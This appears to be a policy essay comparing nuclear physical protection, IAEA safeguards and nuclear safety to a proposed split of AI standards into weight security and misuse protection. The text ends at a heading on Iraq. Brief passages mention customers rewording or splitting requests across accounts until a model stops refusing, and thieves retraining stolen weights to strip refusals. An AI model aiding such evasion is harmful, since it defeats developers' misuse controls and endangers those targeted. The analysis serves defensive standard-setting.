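# Nuclear Physical Protection, Safeguards and Safety as a Model for Dividing AI Security Standards

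## Theft, misuse and the three nuclear regimes

Governments manage the dangers of civil nuclear material under three separate sets of rules. Physical protection guards the material against theft and sabotage. Safeguards are the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses to verify that a state has not diverted its own peaceful material to weapons. Nuclear safety deals with accidents. The three have different histories and are run by different people, though they often apply in the same building.

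Somebody may steal a model from one of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, or a paying customer may use the model to do harm. Several proposals for AI standards treat theft and misuse as separate subjects, and the nuclear regimes seem an obvious precedent for this division.

### What a thief takes and what a customer rents

A trained AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers to improve the model's outputs, and they store what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

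The American research organisation RAND (2024) explained why a thief would target a model's weights. They are the end product of every expensive part of training, including the data, the algorithms and above all the computing, with reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs computing power to run the stolen copy, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, though the structure of the weights may reveal it. These figures date from 2024 and describe models that others have long since overtaken, but what matters is the large gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running a stolen copy.

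A thief also gains privacy. A company that sells access to a model normally keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers reach the model through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Every request passes through the company's systems, so the company can filter requests, watch for abuse and close abusive accounts. It can also train the model to refuse some requests. A thief with a private copy avoids the filters and the monitoring, and can retrain the model to remove the refusals. Nobody can take the copy back. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

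A customer has less than this, but can still ask for help with a fraud or a piece of malware, disguise the purpose, spread the job over several accounts, or keep rewording a request until the model stops refusing. Some will succeed. But the harm then runs through a channel the company still controls, so the company can change its protections quickly once it notices the misuse. It can't do that for a copy on someone else's computers.

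RAND made the same distinction. Its study covers the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and excludes the misuse of legitimate APIs, though RAND acknowledges that such misuse is important. The study also excludes models whose weights have been published by their developers, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. A developer that publishes its weights also gives up the channel through which it could have monitored users. Theft and misuse, as discussed here, therefore concern models whose weights the developer keeps.

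### Fissile material, and three definitions

In the nuclear comparison, fissile material corresponds to model weights. When a neutron strikes an atom of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the atom can split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split other atoms. With enough material in the right arrangement, this chain reaction sustains itself, steadily in a reactor and almost instantaneously in a bomb. Natural uranium is less than one per cent uranium-235, so a bomb-maker needs either a plant to enrich it or a reactor and a chemical plant to produce plutonium. Making the material is the slow and expensive part, so someone who steals it avoids most of the work, and to that extent the comparison with weights is fair.

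The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) defines nuclear safety as proper operating conditions, the prevention of accidents and the mitigation of their consequences, so that workers, the public and the environment are protected from undue radiation risks. Nuclear security is the prevention and detection of, and response to, "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts" involving nuclear or other radioactive material, or associated facilities and activities. Physical protection is the older core of nuclear security. The glossary states that there is no exact distinction between safety and security. Security concerns intentional acts, while safety concerns radiation harm from any cause, so sabotage of a reactor's cooling system falls under both.

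The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines safeguards as the technical means by which the agency verifies that states are meeting their commitments under safeguards agreements. The party under suspicion is the government, which has every authorisation. Inspectors look for diversion, which, under agreements covering all of a state's peaceful material, means removing material from peaceful activities for nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". They do not have to find a bomb programme, because a removal that nobody can account for already meets the definition. The IAEA offers the rest of the world credible assurance, which it distinguishes from absolute assurance, and some deterrence through the risk of early detection.

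### One store of plutonium

Suppose a state keeps a few hundred kilograms of separated plutonium, as powder in sealed cans, in a single building.

The first concern is theft. The 1989 revision of *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, the IAEA's recommendations to states, starts from the possibility that a technically competent group could make a nuclear explosive from stolen plutonium or scatter it as a contaminant. In that revision, which later editions have replaced, two kilograms of plutonium are enough for the strictest protection category. The store therefore has guards, alarms and an inner area open only to a few people whose trustworthiness has been checked. These measures are meant to prevent theft both by people with no authorized access to the plutonium and by employees who work with it.

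Guards do not protect plutonium from the state they work for. If the government decides to send forty cans to a weapons laboratory, the guards will let them through. This is why inspectors come from outside the country. The state keeps accounts of its plutonium, and the inspectors compare them with what is in the building. If cans are missing, the state has to explain why. The inspectors do not stop anyone from taking plutonium, but they make it likely that other governments will hear of it. The method also relies on the fact that plutonium taken from a building is no longer there. A stocktake would not reveal that someone had copied a file of model weights, because the original would still be in place.

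Even if the guards are competent and the government is honest, the plutonium can still kill somebody. If workers put too much of it too close together, or if water gets in among the cans (water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons split plutonium atoms more readily), a chain reaction can start by accident. Engineers call this a criticality accident. It would not go off like a bomb, but the burst of radiation could kill people nearby. Safety engineers therefore limit what goes into each can, fix the distance between cans, and control water in the building, including water needed to put out fires.

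Even moving one can of nuclear material from one shelf to another raises a different question for each regime. The guard needs to know whether the worker had permission to be there, the inspector whether the can still holds what the accounts list, and the engineer how close it now is to the other cans. One of them may find nothing wrong while another has good reason for alarm. Under the IAEA recommendations, protective measures add to safety measures and never replace them. The people in charge of protection should also have access to the state's material accounts, so the separate regimes still share records.

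### What the Statute leaves out

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, dates from October 1956 and came into force in July 1957. Under Article III, the Agency may administer safeguards to ensure that materials, equipment and information it supplies or supervises do not further any military purpose, and it may apply safeguards to other activities when the states concerned ask. The next paragraph allows it to adopt safety standards "for protection of health and minimization of danger to life and property". These standards bind the Agency's own operations and those it assists, and others can request them. Both functions were in the original Statute, since the United Nations treaty series prints the same language. Safeguards expanded greatly in 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force and required its parties without nuclear weapons to accept them on all their peaceful nuclear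 material.

Article III has no paragraph on protecting material from theft. The Statute deals with theft only in Article IX, which requires the Agency to protect material in its own possession against bad weather, unauthorised removal, sabotage and forcible seizure. It has no provision on theft from a state's own stores. The drafters evidently expected the Agency to run depots of fissile material, and they specified in the article on staff that "staff" includes guards.

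The gap began to close in 1972, when a panel of experts convened by the IAEA's Director General produced the first recommendations on physical protection. The IAEA issued a revised version in 1975 and has updated it several times since, but the recommendations remain non-binding. Under the 1989 text, responsibility for physical protection "rests entirely" with the state, and the IAEA advises states on request but disclaims any part in supervising or controlling their systems. A convention added binding duties in 1987, at first mainly for material in international transport. In *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework*, Nilsson (2025), who ran the IAEA's nuclear security office for nine years, still describes nuclear security as a solely national responsibility. The principal safety treaty for power reactors, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, was adopted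 in 1994 and came into force in 1996.

The three nuclear regimes do not seem to have been designed as a set. Article XII of the IAEA Statute gives the same inspectors the job of checking for military use and checking health and safety measures in projects the Agency supports, while the Statute barely covers physical protection. The present division developed over decades, and a good part of it probably reflects what states were willing to let outsiders see. It may still be sensible, but there is no original design rationale to borrow, so anyone who wants to copy the division for AI has to justify it afresh.

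### The trouble with the word "safeguards"

AI companies use "safeguards" to mean the refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks that guard a deployed model against misuse by customers. In the nuclear field, the word means an outside body's checks on the owner. These detect and report misuse, whereas the AI measures mostly aim to prevent it. Readers who know the nuclear sense may assume that an AI company's "safeguards" involve independent inspectors, when the company's policy describes only its own software. It is safer to keep "safeguards" for the nuclear checks and call the AI measures "misuse protections".

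Nuclear terminology is not entirely consistent either. Article IX of the Statute requires that material in the Agency's depots be "safeguarded against" theft, which is a matter of physical protection. Inspectors also use "misuse" as a technical term. The IAEA gives the example of a state that puts undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor and removes the plutonium that forms there. The misuser in that case is the reactor's lawful operator, whereas in AI the word usually refers to a customer.

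### The proposal, and four questions to put to it

The proposal is to write two standards for AI. A weight security standard would set how well a developer must protect its weights, and against which attackers. A use standard would cover who may access a deployed model, on what terms, and how the developer prevents, detects and responds to abuse. As with the plutonium store, the case for separating them is that theft and misuse need different defences. A better lock on the server room does not stop a paying customer from asking for malware, and thieves can still steal the weights of a model that refuses to write it.

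However, the fit with the nuclear regimes is loose. In the plutonium store, the party that might divert the material is its lawful holder. The lawful holder of the weights is the AI company, and the customer never holds them. A customer is in roughly the position of a household that buys electricity from a reactor, although a model, unlike electricity, can give advice. Customer misuse therefore has no clear counterpart among the three nuclear problems, while both AI standards might omit the nuclear problem of the untrustworthy owner without anyone having decided that they should. It is also not obvious which of the two standards should cover distillation, in which a customer collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. This reproduces some of the capability without copying any weights.

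Scholars disagree about how well the analogy holds given these differences. Asking the same four questions about every nuclear regime and AI arrangement makes the comparison less subjective.

1. *What is under control?* In the plutonium store, physical protection and safeguards control where the material goes, while safety controls its condition and arrangement. For AI the object might be a file, a service, or the conduct of a person who uses the service.

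2. *Who is under suspicion?* It may be an outsider, an employee, the owner or, where accidents are concerned, nobody in particular. Measures against one of these can be worthless against another, as with the guards who hold the door.

3. *Who checks?* A state can check its own guards, and under the recommendations it is the state that licenses nuclear activities and reviews their protection. It cannot credibly check itself for diversion. Much depends, for AI, on whether the company that writes the rules for its model is also the only one to examine whether they work.

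4. *What stays secret?* The IAEA recommends that states protect detailed information about how they guard their material, since a plan of the alarms is a present to a burglar. Safeguards require a state to open its accounts to foreigners. The Statute in turn forbids IAEA staff to disclose the industrial secrets they learn on duty, although the Agency reports its conclusions every year. With accidents there is usually more to gain from telling other operators what went wrong. A single AI standard for theft and use together would have to choose one rule of disclosure for all of this, or contain several.

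## Physical protection: guarding material against thieves

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which dates from October 1979 and came into force in February 1987, set the first binding international rules against nuclear theft. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the text along with the 2005 Amendment. The original Convention required states to protect material at fixed levels only during international transport, not while it was stored or used at home. States also could not export material without assurances that it would be protected at those levels on the way. Most of the other articles applied to domestic material too, but they dealt with crime by requiring states to make the theft of nuclear material a punishable offence, prosecute or extradite suspects on their territory, and help one another recover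 stolen material.

The Amendment obliges each party to establish a protection regime, backed by laws and a regulator, for nuclear facilities and for peaceful nuclear material in domestic use, storage and transport. It also added sabotage to the treaty's scope, meaning any deliberate act against a facility or material that could endanger people or the environment through radiation, and it requires states to punish nuclear smuggling. The treaty does not cover military material.

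Governments took almost eleven years to bring the Amendment into force. It needed acceptance by two-thirds of the Convention's parties, and the number required rose as more states joined the Convention. Nicaragua supplied the last of the 102 acceptances in April 2016, and the Amendment took effect on 8 May. It had 138 parties in April 2025, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's status page, *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, lists the same number. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, counts 163 states that have ratified the original Convention. So about twenty-five states have accepted the Convention's rules on shipments and crime without accepting the duty to guard material at home.

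The Amendment is vague even for the states that accepted it. Its twelve "fundamental principles", on matters such as licensing, layered defences and contingency plans, apply only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". The fixed protection levels of 1979 are still binding only for international transport. Inside a country, the treaty requires an "appropriate" regime, and regulators mostly rely on the IAEA's recommendations to decide what that means.

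### The recommendations and their categories

Those recommendations are known by their IAEA document number, INFCIRC/225. The current text is the fifth revision, *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, which dates from 2010 and was published in 2011. It is not binding by itself, but *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* explains that some bilateral agreements make INFCIRC/225 the required standard for material that one country supplies to another. An American export rule, which FindLaw reproduces, likewise requires countries receiving American nuclear material to provide protection at least comparable to the fifth revision. The nuclear security specialist Sarah Case Lackner reports in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* that many national regulators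 follow the spirit of the text without following it word for word.

INFCIRC/225 centres on a table that ranks nuclear material by type, quantity and whether it has been irradiated in a reactor. The Convention contains the same table.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | over 500 g, under 2 kg | over 15 g, up to 500 g |
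| Uranium-233, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | over 500 g, under 2 kg | over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | over 1 kg, under 5 kg | over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% | none | 10 kg or more | over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to less than 10% | none | none | 10 kg or more |
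| Irradiated fuel made from natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, or thorium | none | all | none |

The Convention requires Category III material to be stored in an area with controlled access. Category II material needs a barrier with few entrances and constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices. Only people who have passed a trustworthiness check may enter Category I storage, and its guards must be in close communication with response forces. The quantity thresholds for these categories are meant for protection against theft, and safeguards inspectors use a separate, larger figure called the significant quantity.

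Three kilograms of separated plutonium belongs in Category I because it is over the two-kilogram threshold. A thief could carry it in a bag, since a metal can stops most of its radiation, and nobody would need a reactor or a reprocessing plant to use it.

The same three kilograms of plutonium inside spent fuel from an ordinary power reactor fall into Category II. Plutonium makes up only about one per cent of such fuel, so a thief would have to take roughly 300 kilograms of it, in an assembly about four metres long. The fuel is also intensely radioactive. Thieves would need lifting equipment and a heavily shielded cask to move it, then a chemical plant with remote handling to extract the plutonium. The categories differ because a thief would have more work left to do to make a bomb from spent fuel. An encrypted copy of an AI model's weights is roughly comparable, because it is of little use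 to a thief without the key.

Radiation also matters for other kinds of fuel. Fuel that started in Category I or II may drop one category while its radiation exceeds 1 gray per hour at one metre without shielding. (The gray is a unit of absorbed radiation; a whole-body dose of about four grays kills around half of people who go untreated.) At the threshold, a thief standing a metre away would take about four hours to absorb that dose. That would hardly stop someone who needs only minutes and is willing to fall ill later, so the fuel's weight and the chemistry needed to process it probably protect it more. The radiation also fades over time. Once it falls to 1 gray per hour or less, the table treats the material as unirradiated, and three kilograms of plutonium return to Category I.

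### Which attackers, and how much protection

The table ranks the material a thief might want, but a designer also has to know what kind of attacker to expect. A wall that delays two men with bolt cutters may be useless against six with explosives and a truck. States therefore use a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a protection system must defeat, including their numbers, weapons, tools and inside help. The government writes it from its own threat assessment, and the operator then has to show that the system can defeat those attackers. The details are sensitive because they reveal which attacks the designers did not plan for.

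Each state decides which threats its nuclear sites must withstand, so two countries may protect similar plutonium against quite different threats. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) proposes a minimum threat for nuclear power plants and Category I material everywhere. Every such site would have to withstand a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed outsiders working in more than one team, and both working together. The minimum would also include cyber attacks, drones and plausible tactics that nobody has yet used. NTI wants it added to the IAEA's more detailed implementing guides, so states would still make the final choice but would find it harder to defend an unusually mild threat description.

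The graded approach matches the strength of protection to the harm at stake. Under the Amendment, a state should consider the current threat, the nature and attractiveness of the material, and the consequences of theft and sabotage. Theft and sabotage can call for different levels of protection. Spent fuel in a cooling pool ranks below separated plutonium as a theft risk, but an attack on the pool could spread contamination over a wide area, so the building may still need very strong protection. A state may exempt material if it reasonably decides that the risk is small, and leave its care to "prudent management practice".

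Both ideas transfer easily to a standard for securing model weights, because they require only that someone can rank the assets and describe the attackers. RAND's security levels for model weights are already defined by the strongest attacker each level is meant to stop.

### An eleven-minute theft

A wall can delay determined thieves until guards arrive, but it cannot keep them out forever. *A State's Physical Protection Regime*, a workshop text on the fifth revision, therefore defines access delay by the extra time an adversary needs to get in or out.

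Suppose a theft takes 11 minutes from the fence to the getaway, and the guards need 7 minutes to reach the thieves after an alarm. If a sensor detects the thieves at minute 2, the guards arrive at minute 9, with two minutes to spare. If the first detection comes at minute 5, the guards arrive at minute 12, and the thieves left a minute ago. In general, the guards interrupt the theft only if

*D* + *R* < *T*,

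where *D* is the moment of detection, *R* the response time and *T* the length of the whole theft. Here detection has to come before minute 4. A perfect alarm at minute 6 only tells the guards what they have lost.

Delay is therefore useful only after detection. Suppose the first sensor goes off at minute 5, and the plant fits a stronger vault door that holds the thieves for two more minutes. The theft now takes 13 minutes, and the guards, who arrive at minute 12, catch them. If the plant instead spends the money on a thicker outer fence with no sensor, the theft also takes 13 minutes, but the alarm goes off at minute 7 and the guards arrive at minute 14, one minute too late, as they would have been without the upgrade.

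The operator also has to believe an alarm is real before calling the guards. If the operator spends two minutes checking cameras first, an intruder is detected at minute 2 but the guards don't arrive until minute 11, which leaves no margin. Slow reactions to alarms were part of the problem at Y-12, an American uranium plant that protesters broke into in 2012.

Sensors miss people, too, so designers work with probabilities. For example, a fence sensor at minute 1 might detect 70 per cent of intruders and a door sensor at minute 3 might detect 80 per cent. If they fail independently, 6 per cent of intruders get past both (0.3 × 0.2), so the chance of detection in time is 94 per cent. If guards who arrive in time win nine encounters out of ten, the system stops about 85 per cent of attempts (0.94 × 0.9). These numbers are invented, and real ones are scarce because few plants have ever faced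 a serious attack. The sensors may also not fail independently, since one employee could switch off both.

For a file, copying time can serve as the delay. A terabyte of weights takes nearly 28 hours to copy at 10 megabytes a second, which gives defenders ample time to cut the connection. If they fail, the Convention's duty to help recover stolen material has no useful equivalent, since nobody can take back a copied file.

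### Employees who are already inside

According to NTI, insiders were involved in nearly every documented case of nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. An employee with a pass may start the theft in the inner area, beyond most of the sensors, which removes most of the eleven minutes. He also does not have to take everything at once. NTI notes that nearly all known thefts of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) involved bulk material, usually powder. A few grams missing from a large batch of powder are much harder to notice than a missing can.

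The defences against employees are therefore different. The state or the operator checks people's backgrounds before letting them near Category I material. Access rules keep out anyone without a reason to be there, and a two-person rule prevents anybody from being alone with the material or with vital equipment. Regularly measuring the stock can reveal a slow theft that no alarm would register, which is one reason the people in charge of protection need the material accounts.

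Physical protection is not foolproof. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 nuclear power plant in Belgium, and investigators never identified the culprit. They found that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium responded with more surveillance and wider use of two-person and three-person rules. These rules make sabotage by one person much harder, but they depend on the second person not being an accomplice.

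### Who checks the guards

Responsibility for physical protection "rests entirely" with the state, a line from the older recommendations that the Amendment made treaty law. The state licenses operators, inspects their sites and punishes failures, while the operator has prime responsibility for the protection itself. The regulator should be independent of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. This rule is sensible, but both bodies still answer to the same government, and no foreign inspector has a right to visit.

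The IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service sends teams of outside experts to review a country's arrangements and suggest improvements, but only at the country's invitation. It has carried out more than 100 missions since 1996, over half of them since the fifth revision appeared. By NTI's count, only a third of the countries with nuclear material or facilities have asked for a mission in the past five years. The missions may well be useful to the countries that invite them, but nobody can send one to a government that doesn't want to learn about its weaknesses or doesn't want others to learn about them.

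Confidentiality rules make protection even harder for outsiders to judge. The Convention doesn't require states to supply information that would endanger their security or the physical protection of their material, and a state that receives information in confidence may pass it on only with the sender's consent. A foreign government therefore can't tell whether a state that keeps quiet is guarding its material well.

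NTI suggests that states could publish their regulations and budgets, include judgements on security performance in regulators' annual reports, and review serious incidents in public after removing site details. Regulations seem fairly safe to publish, but thieves could exploit a recent failure at a named plant until somebody fixes it, so publishing the failure would probably have to wait for the repair. For AI, physical protection is therefore a good precedent for how to write a weight security standard but a poor one for independent checking. A government that wants outsiders to test AI companies' security will need another precedent.

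### A revision fifteen years on

The fifth revision of INFCIRC/225 is becoming outdated. Lackner reports that the IAEA began reviewing its main security publications in 2019 and that member states decided in 2024 to revise the top four together. The responsible committee of member states approved the project plans at the end of that year, and technical experts began meeting in early 2025. The plans include clearer definitions and better treatment of computer security, insiders, new technologies and the overlap with safety. NTI still described the revision as under way in February 2026.

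Computer security is the most obvious gap. Lackner points out that the fifth revision never uses the term and mentions cyber attack in only two places. She and NTI both want computer security covered throughout the text rather than in its own chapter, which readers might treat as optional. NTI also finds the treatment of insiders too thin. The current text mainly describes how to identify threats, and NTI asks for continuous monitoring.

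Another complaint concerns how the category table treats high-assay low-enriched uranium, which is enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent and used in several new reactor designs. No quantity of uranium enriched below 20 per cent reaches Category I, so a store with tonnes of this fuel would stay in Category II or III. NTI wants the IAEA to study how attractive the fuel is to thieves, at different enrichments and in different forms, before deciding what protection it needs. NTI does not claim that the fuel belongs in Category I.

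NTI's deeper criticism is that the fifth revision defines performance testing largely as a check that the system matches its design and meets its requirements. At the plant in the eleven-minute example, such a check might confirm that the sensor, the wall and the guard force are all in place, but it could easily miss that the guards now take nine minutes to arrive, which is long enough to lose the material even if the thieves are detected at minute 2. NTI recommends mock attacks in which a team really tries to defeat the system, managed by a unit that does not run the system day to day. It also notes that no version of INFCIRC/225 has advised states to keep weapons-usable material at fewer sites, which would leave fewer sites to guard.

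How much of this will survive is uncertain, because every member state has to agree to the final text. Lackner therefore argues for a modest revision. A short list of changes is more likely to be adopted quickly, and many laws and agreements refer to a particular revision, so a dramatic rewrite might take years to have any effect. NTI's list is much longer, and some of its items, such as public reporting on security performance, seem hard for secretive governments to accept. Mock attacks still seem worth arguing for, because the timing calculation is reliable only if the response time used in it is accurate.

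Lackner advises against naming particular threats from new technology in a text that has to last at least ten years. She would put the general duty in the recommendations and the technical detail in lower-level guides, which the IAEA can update more often. An AI security standard would need this arrangement even more, because the tools for attacking AI systems change much faster than physical barriers do.

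## IAEA safeguards: checking the lawful holder

Guards do not protect against the government that employs them, and that government can rewrite the operator's licence or replace the regulator without breaking its own law. A design basis threat does not help either, because the government writes that list of attackers and would have to include itself.

In its 1965 safeguards document, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the IAEA explained that governments are open to suspicion because peaceful nuclear technology is "closely coupled" with the technology for making weapons material. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also enrich uranium to weapons grade, and an ordinary uranium-fuelled reactor produces plutonium whether or not anyone wants it. Under the 1965 system, safeguards covered particular plants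 and shipments, often because a supplier had insisted on them, and a state could run other plants without inspection.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) closed that gap on paper by requiring safeguards on all peaceful material. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153, sets out the standard terms for NPT members without nuclear weapons. These terms apply to material under the state's control at home and abroad. One awkward exception lets a state take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine fuel, if it first makes an arrangement with the Agency.

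Safeguards cover much less in some states than in others. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voluntarily offer some facilities for inspection. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* quotes the IAEA's conclusion that material in selected facilities in these states stayed in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards only on specified items. The nuclear precedent for inspecting the owner is therefore weakest in the United States and China, where an AI version would matter most because most of the leading AI companies are there.

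### From the first declaration to the Security Council

Safeguards begin with the state's own records and reports. INFCIRC/153 requires each state to run a national accounting system and to send the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force. The state also describes the design of each plant so that the IAEA can divide it into "material balance areas", zones such as a single store or production line where all material is measured as it enters and leaves. The operator records each movement, and the state reports it within 30 days of the end of the month. If an unusual event suggests that material may have been lost, the state must send a special report without delay.

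A dishonest state could invent its figures, so the Agency compares them with one another and with the figures of whoever sent or received the material, sometimes in another country. It also sends inspectors, who audit the operator's books, count cans and fuel assemblies, weigh some of them, measure the radiation they give off and take samples for a laboratory. Routine inspections take place at agreed points in declared plants. The Agency must give at least 24 hours' notice where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and usually at least a week elsewhere, though it may carry out some routine inspections unannounced. A state can refuse individual inspectors, but if it keeps refusing them, the Director General can take the matter to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states.

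Inspectors are not on site all the time at most plants, so they leave seals and cameras behind. For decades the usual seal was a metal cap closed over a loop of wire. Inspectors recorded the random scratches inside the cap before fitting it, and later took it back to Vienna to check whether they matched. A seal shows that a container has stayed shut, so inspectors need not measure the contents again, but it does not hold anyone up for long. Cameras serve the same purpose for a room or a fuel pond. Specialists call the result "continuity of knowledge". A broken seal or failed camera does not show that material is missing, but inspectors have to go back and measure it.

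The Agency then draws a conclusion about each state every year. Inspectors cannot punish anyone. If they find a problem that the state does not resolve, the Director General reports it to the Board. The Board can tell the state to act at once where this is essential and urgent. It can also report the state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the Agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted. This test puts the burden on the state, so a government that keeps inspectors out can fail it even if all its material is still in place. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, and these are the same five countries that the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

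### How much material, and how quickly

Under INFCIRC/153, the Agency's objective is to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of material in good time, but the document gives no figures. These are in the IAEA (2022) safeguards glossary.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg | one month |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | one month |
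| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | one year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | one year |

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material a state would need for a first bomb, including what it would lose while shaping the metal. This is more than the physical minimum. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and a skilled weapons laboratory could probably build one with less.

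The timeliness goals depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The glossary estimates seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure oxides, and one to three months for spent fuel. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the assumptions behind such estimates, which are that the state has already built the conversion facilities, tested the processes with dummy materials, and assembled all the other parts of the weapon. These assumptions are sensible for an adversary that has had years to prepare. But the one-month goal for separated plutonium is longer than the conversion time it is supposed to match, so a well-prepared state could finish making the parts before an inspector arrives at the end of the month.

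Detection is fairly easy where the material comes in separate items. For example, if a store holds 100 identical cans, each with 0.8 kg of plutonium, the state has to replace ten of them with dummies to get 8 kg. If inspectors pick 20 cans at random and measure them well enough to recognise a dummy, they have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. They can seal the cans afterwards.

### A plant that handles eight tonnes

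It is much harder in a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid and separates the plutonium chemically, and some of the plutonium is always in pipes, tanks, filters and waste. There is nothing to count, so the operator measures volumes, weights and concentrations and works out a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

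If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 540 kg, then 10 kg is unaccounted for. That is more than a significant quantity, but all four numbers are measurements, so the gap may only be measurement error.

The glossary gives 1 per cent as the measurement uncertainty to expect at a plutonium reprocessing plant. For a plant with a throughput of 8,000 kg a year, one standard deviation is therefore 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. Even if nobody had taken any plutonium, the plant would show an apparent gain or loss of more than 80 kg in about a third of years, and more than 8 kg missing in 46 per cent of years.

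The inspectors need a threshold above which they treat a loss as suspicious. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years, and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the threshold is 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. The chance of an alarm then depends on how much the state takes over the year:

| Plutonium taken | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5% |
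| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16.5 | 50% |
| 234 kg | about 29 | 90% |

So a state that takes enough for one bomb raises the chance of an alarm from 5 to 6 per cent. To detect that diversion 90 per cent of the time, the inspectors would need a standard deviation of about 2.7 kg, or 0.034 per cent of the plant's throughput, which no reprocessing plant is likely to achieve.

More frequent balances help somewhat. The same plant handles about 667 kg in a month. If the 1 per cent error still holds, the standard deviation falls to 6.7 kg and the alarm threshold to 11 kg. A state that takes 8 kg in a single month then has about a one in three chance of triggering the alarm. If it takes two-thirds of a kilogram every month instead, the chance in any one month is back to 6 per cent. Twelve tests a year also mean more false alarms. If the monthly errors are independent, a plant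 from which nothing is taken will have at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years. The errors may not be independent, since an instrument that reads slightly high in January will probably still read high in June. Frequent balances also require the operator to measure what is inside the pipes while the plant is running.

Accounting alone therefore can't give timely warning at a plant of this size, so inspectors also rely on other evidence. They check during construction that the drawings show every pipe, monitor doors and transfer routes with cameras and radiation detectors, and may be present whenever the largest plants operate. These measures don't make the material balance more accurate, but they make it harder to remove plutonium from the building, because a diverter who can hide 8 kg within the measurement error still has to get it past the detectors.

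The calculation is a reason for caution about applying safeguards to AI. Nuclear material can't be duplicated, and inspectors have decades of experience and the right to enter the building, but their accounting still leaves an error equal to the material for several bombs. Model weights can be copied, so inspectors can't account for them this way at all, which is partly why proposals for AI inspection tend to count chips instead.

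### Three kilograms to a guard and to an inspector

Three kilograms of separated plutonium is in the top physical protection category but is less than a significant quantity, which is 8 kg. The thresholds also differ for highly enriched uranium, where the top category starts at 5 kg of uranium-235 and a significant quantity is 25 kg.

The two figures are consistent because they are used to answer different questions about different adversaries. A guard has to worry that a stolen bag is one of several, that the thieves have a second source, or that they will scatter the plutonium instead of building a weapon. He also has little reason to wait for a larger quantity before applying strict protection, because one locked room protects three kilograms about as well as thirty. The inspector deals with a government that may already own tonnes of material lawfully. Three kilograms is of little use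 to such a government until it has more, and the inspector needs a target quantity to decide how many cans to measure and how often to return.

States must still declare amounts below the larger figure and may not divert them. INFCIRC/153 lets a state ask for exemption on no more than a kilogram of fissile material in total.

Natural uranium shows the difference more clearly because the order is reversed. Ten tonnes of it is one significant quantity, yet it falls outside all three protection categories. Thieves would need lorries to take it and could do very little with it, but a state with an enrichment plant or a suitable reactor could turn it into a bomb. Under a single scale of danger, regulators would have to either guard ten tonnes of ore concentrate like plutonium or stop asking governments to account for it. An AI threshold written to decide which weights need guarding could be just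 as wrong for deciding which developers or governments need inspecting.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

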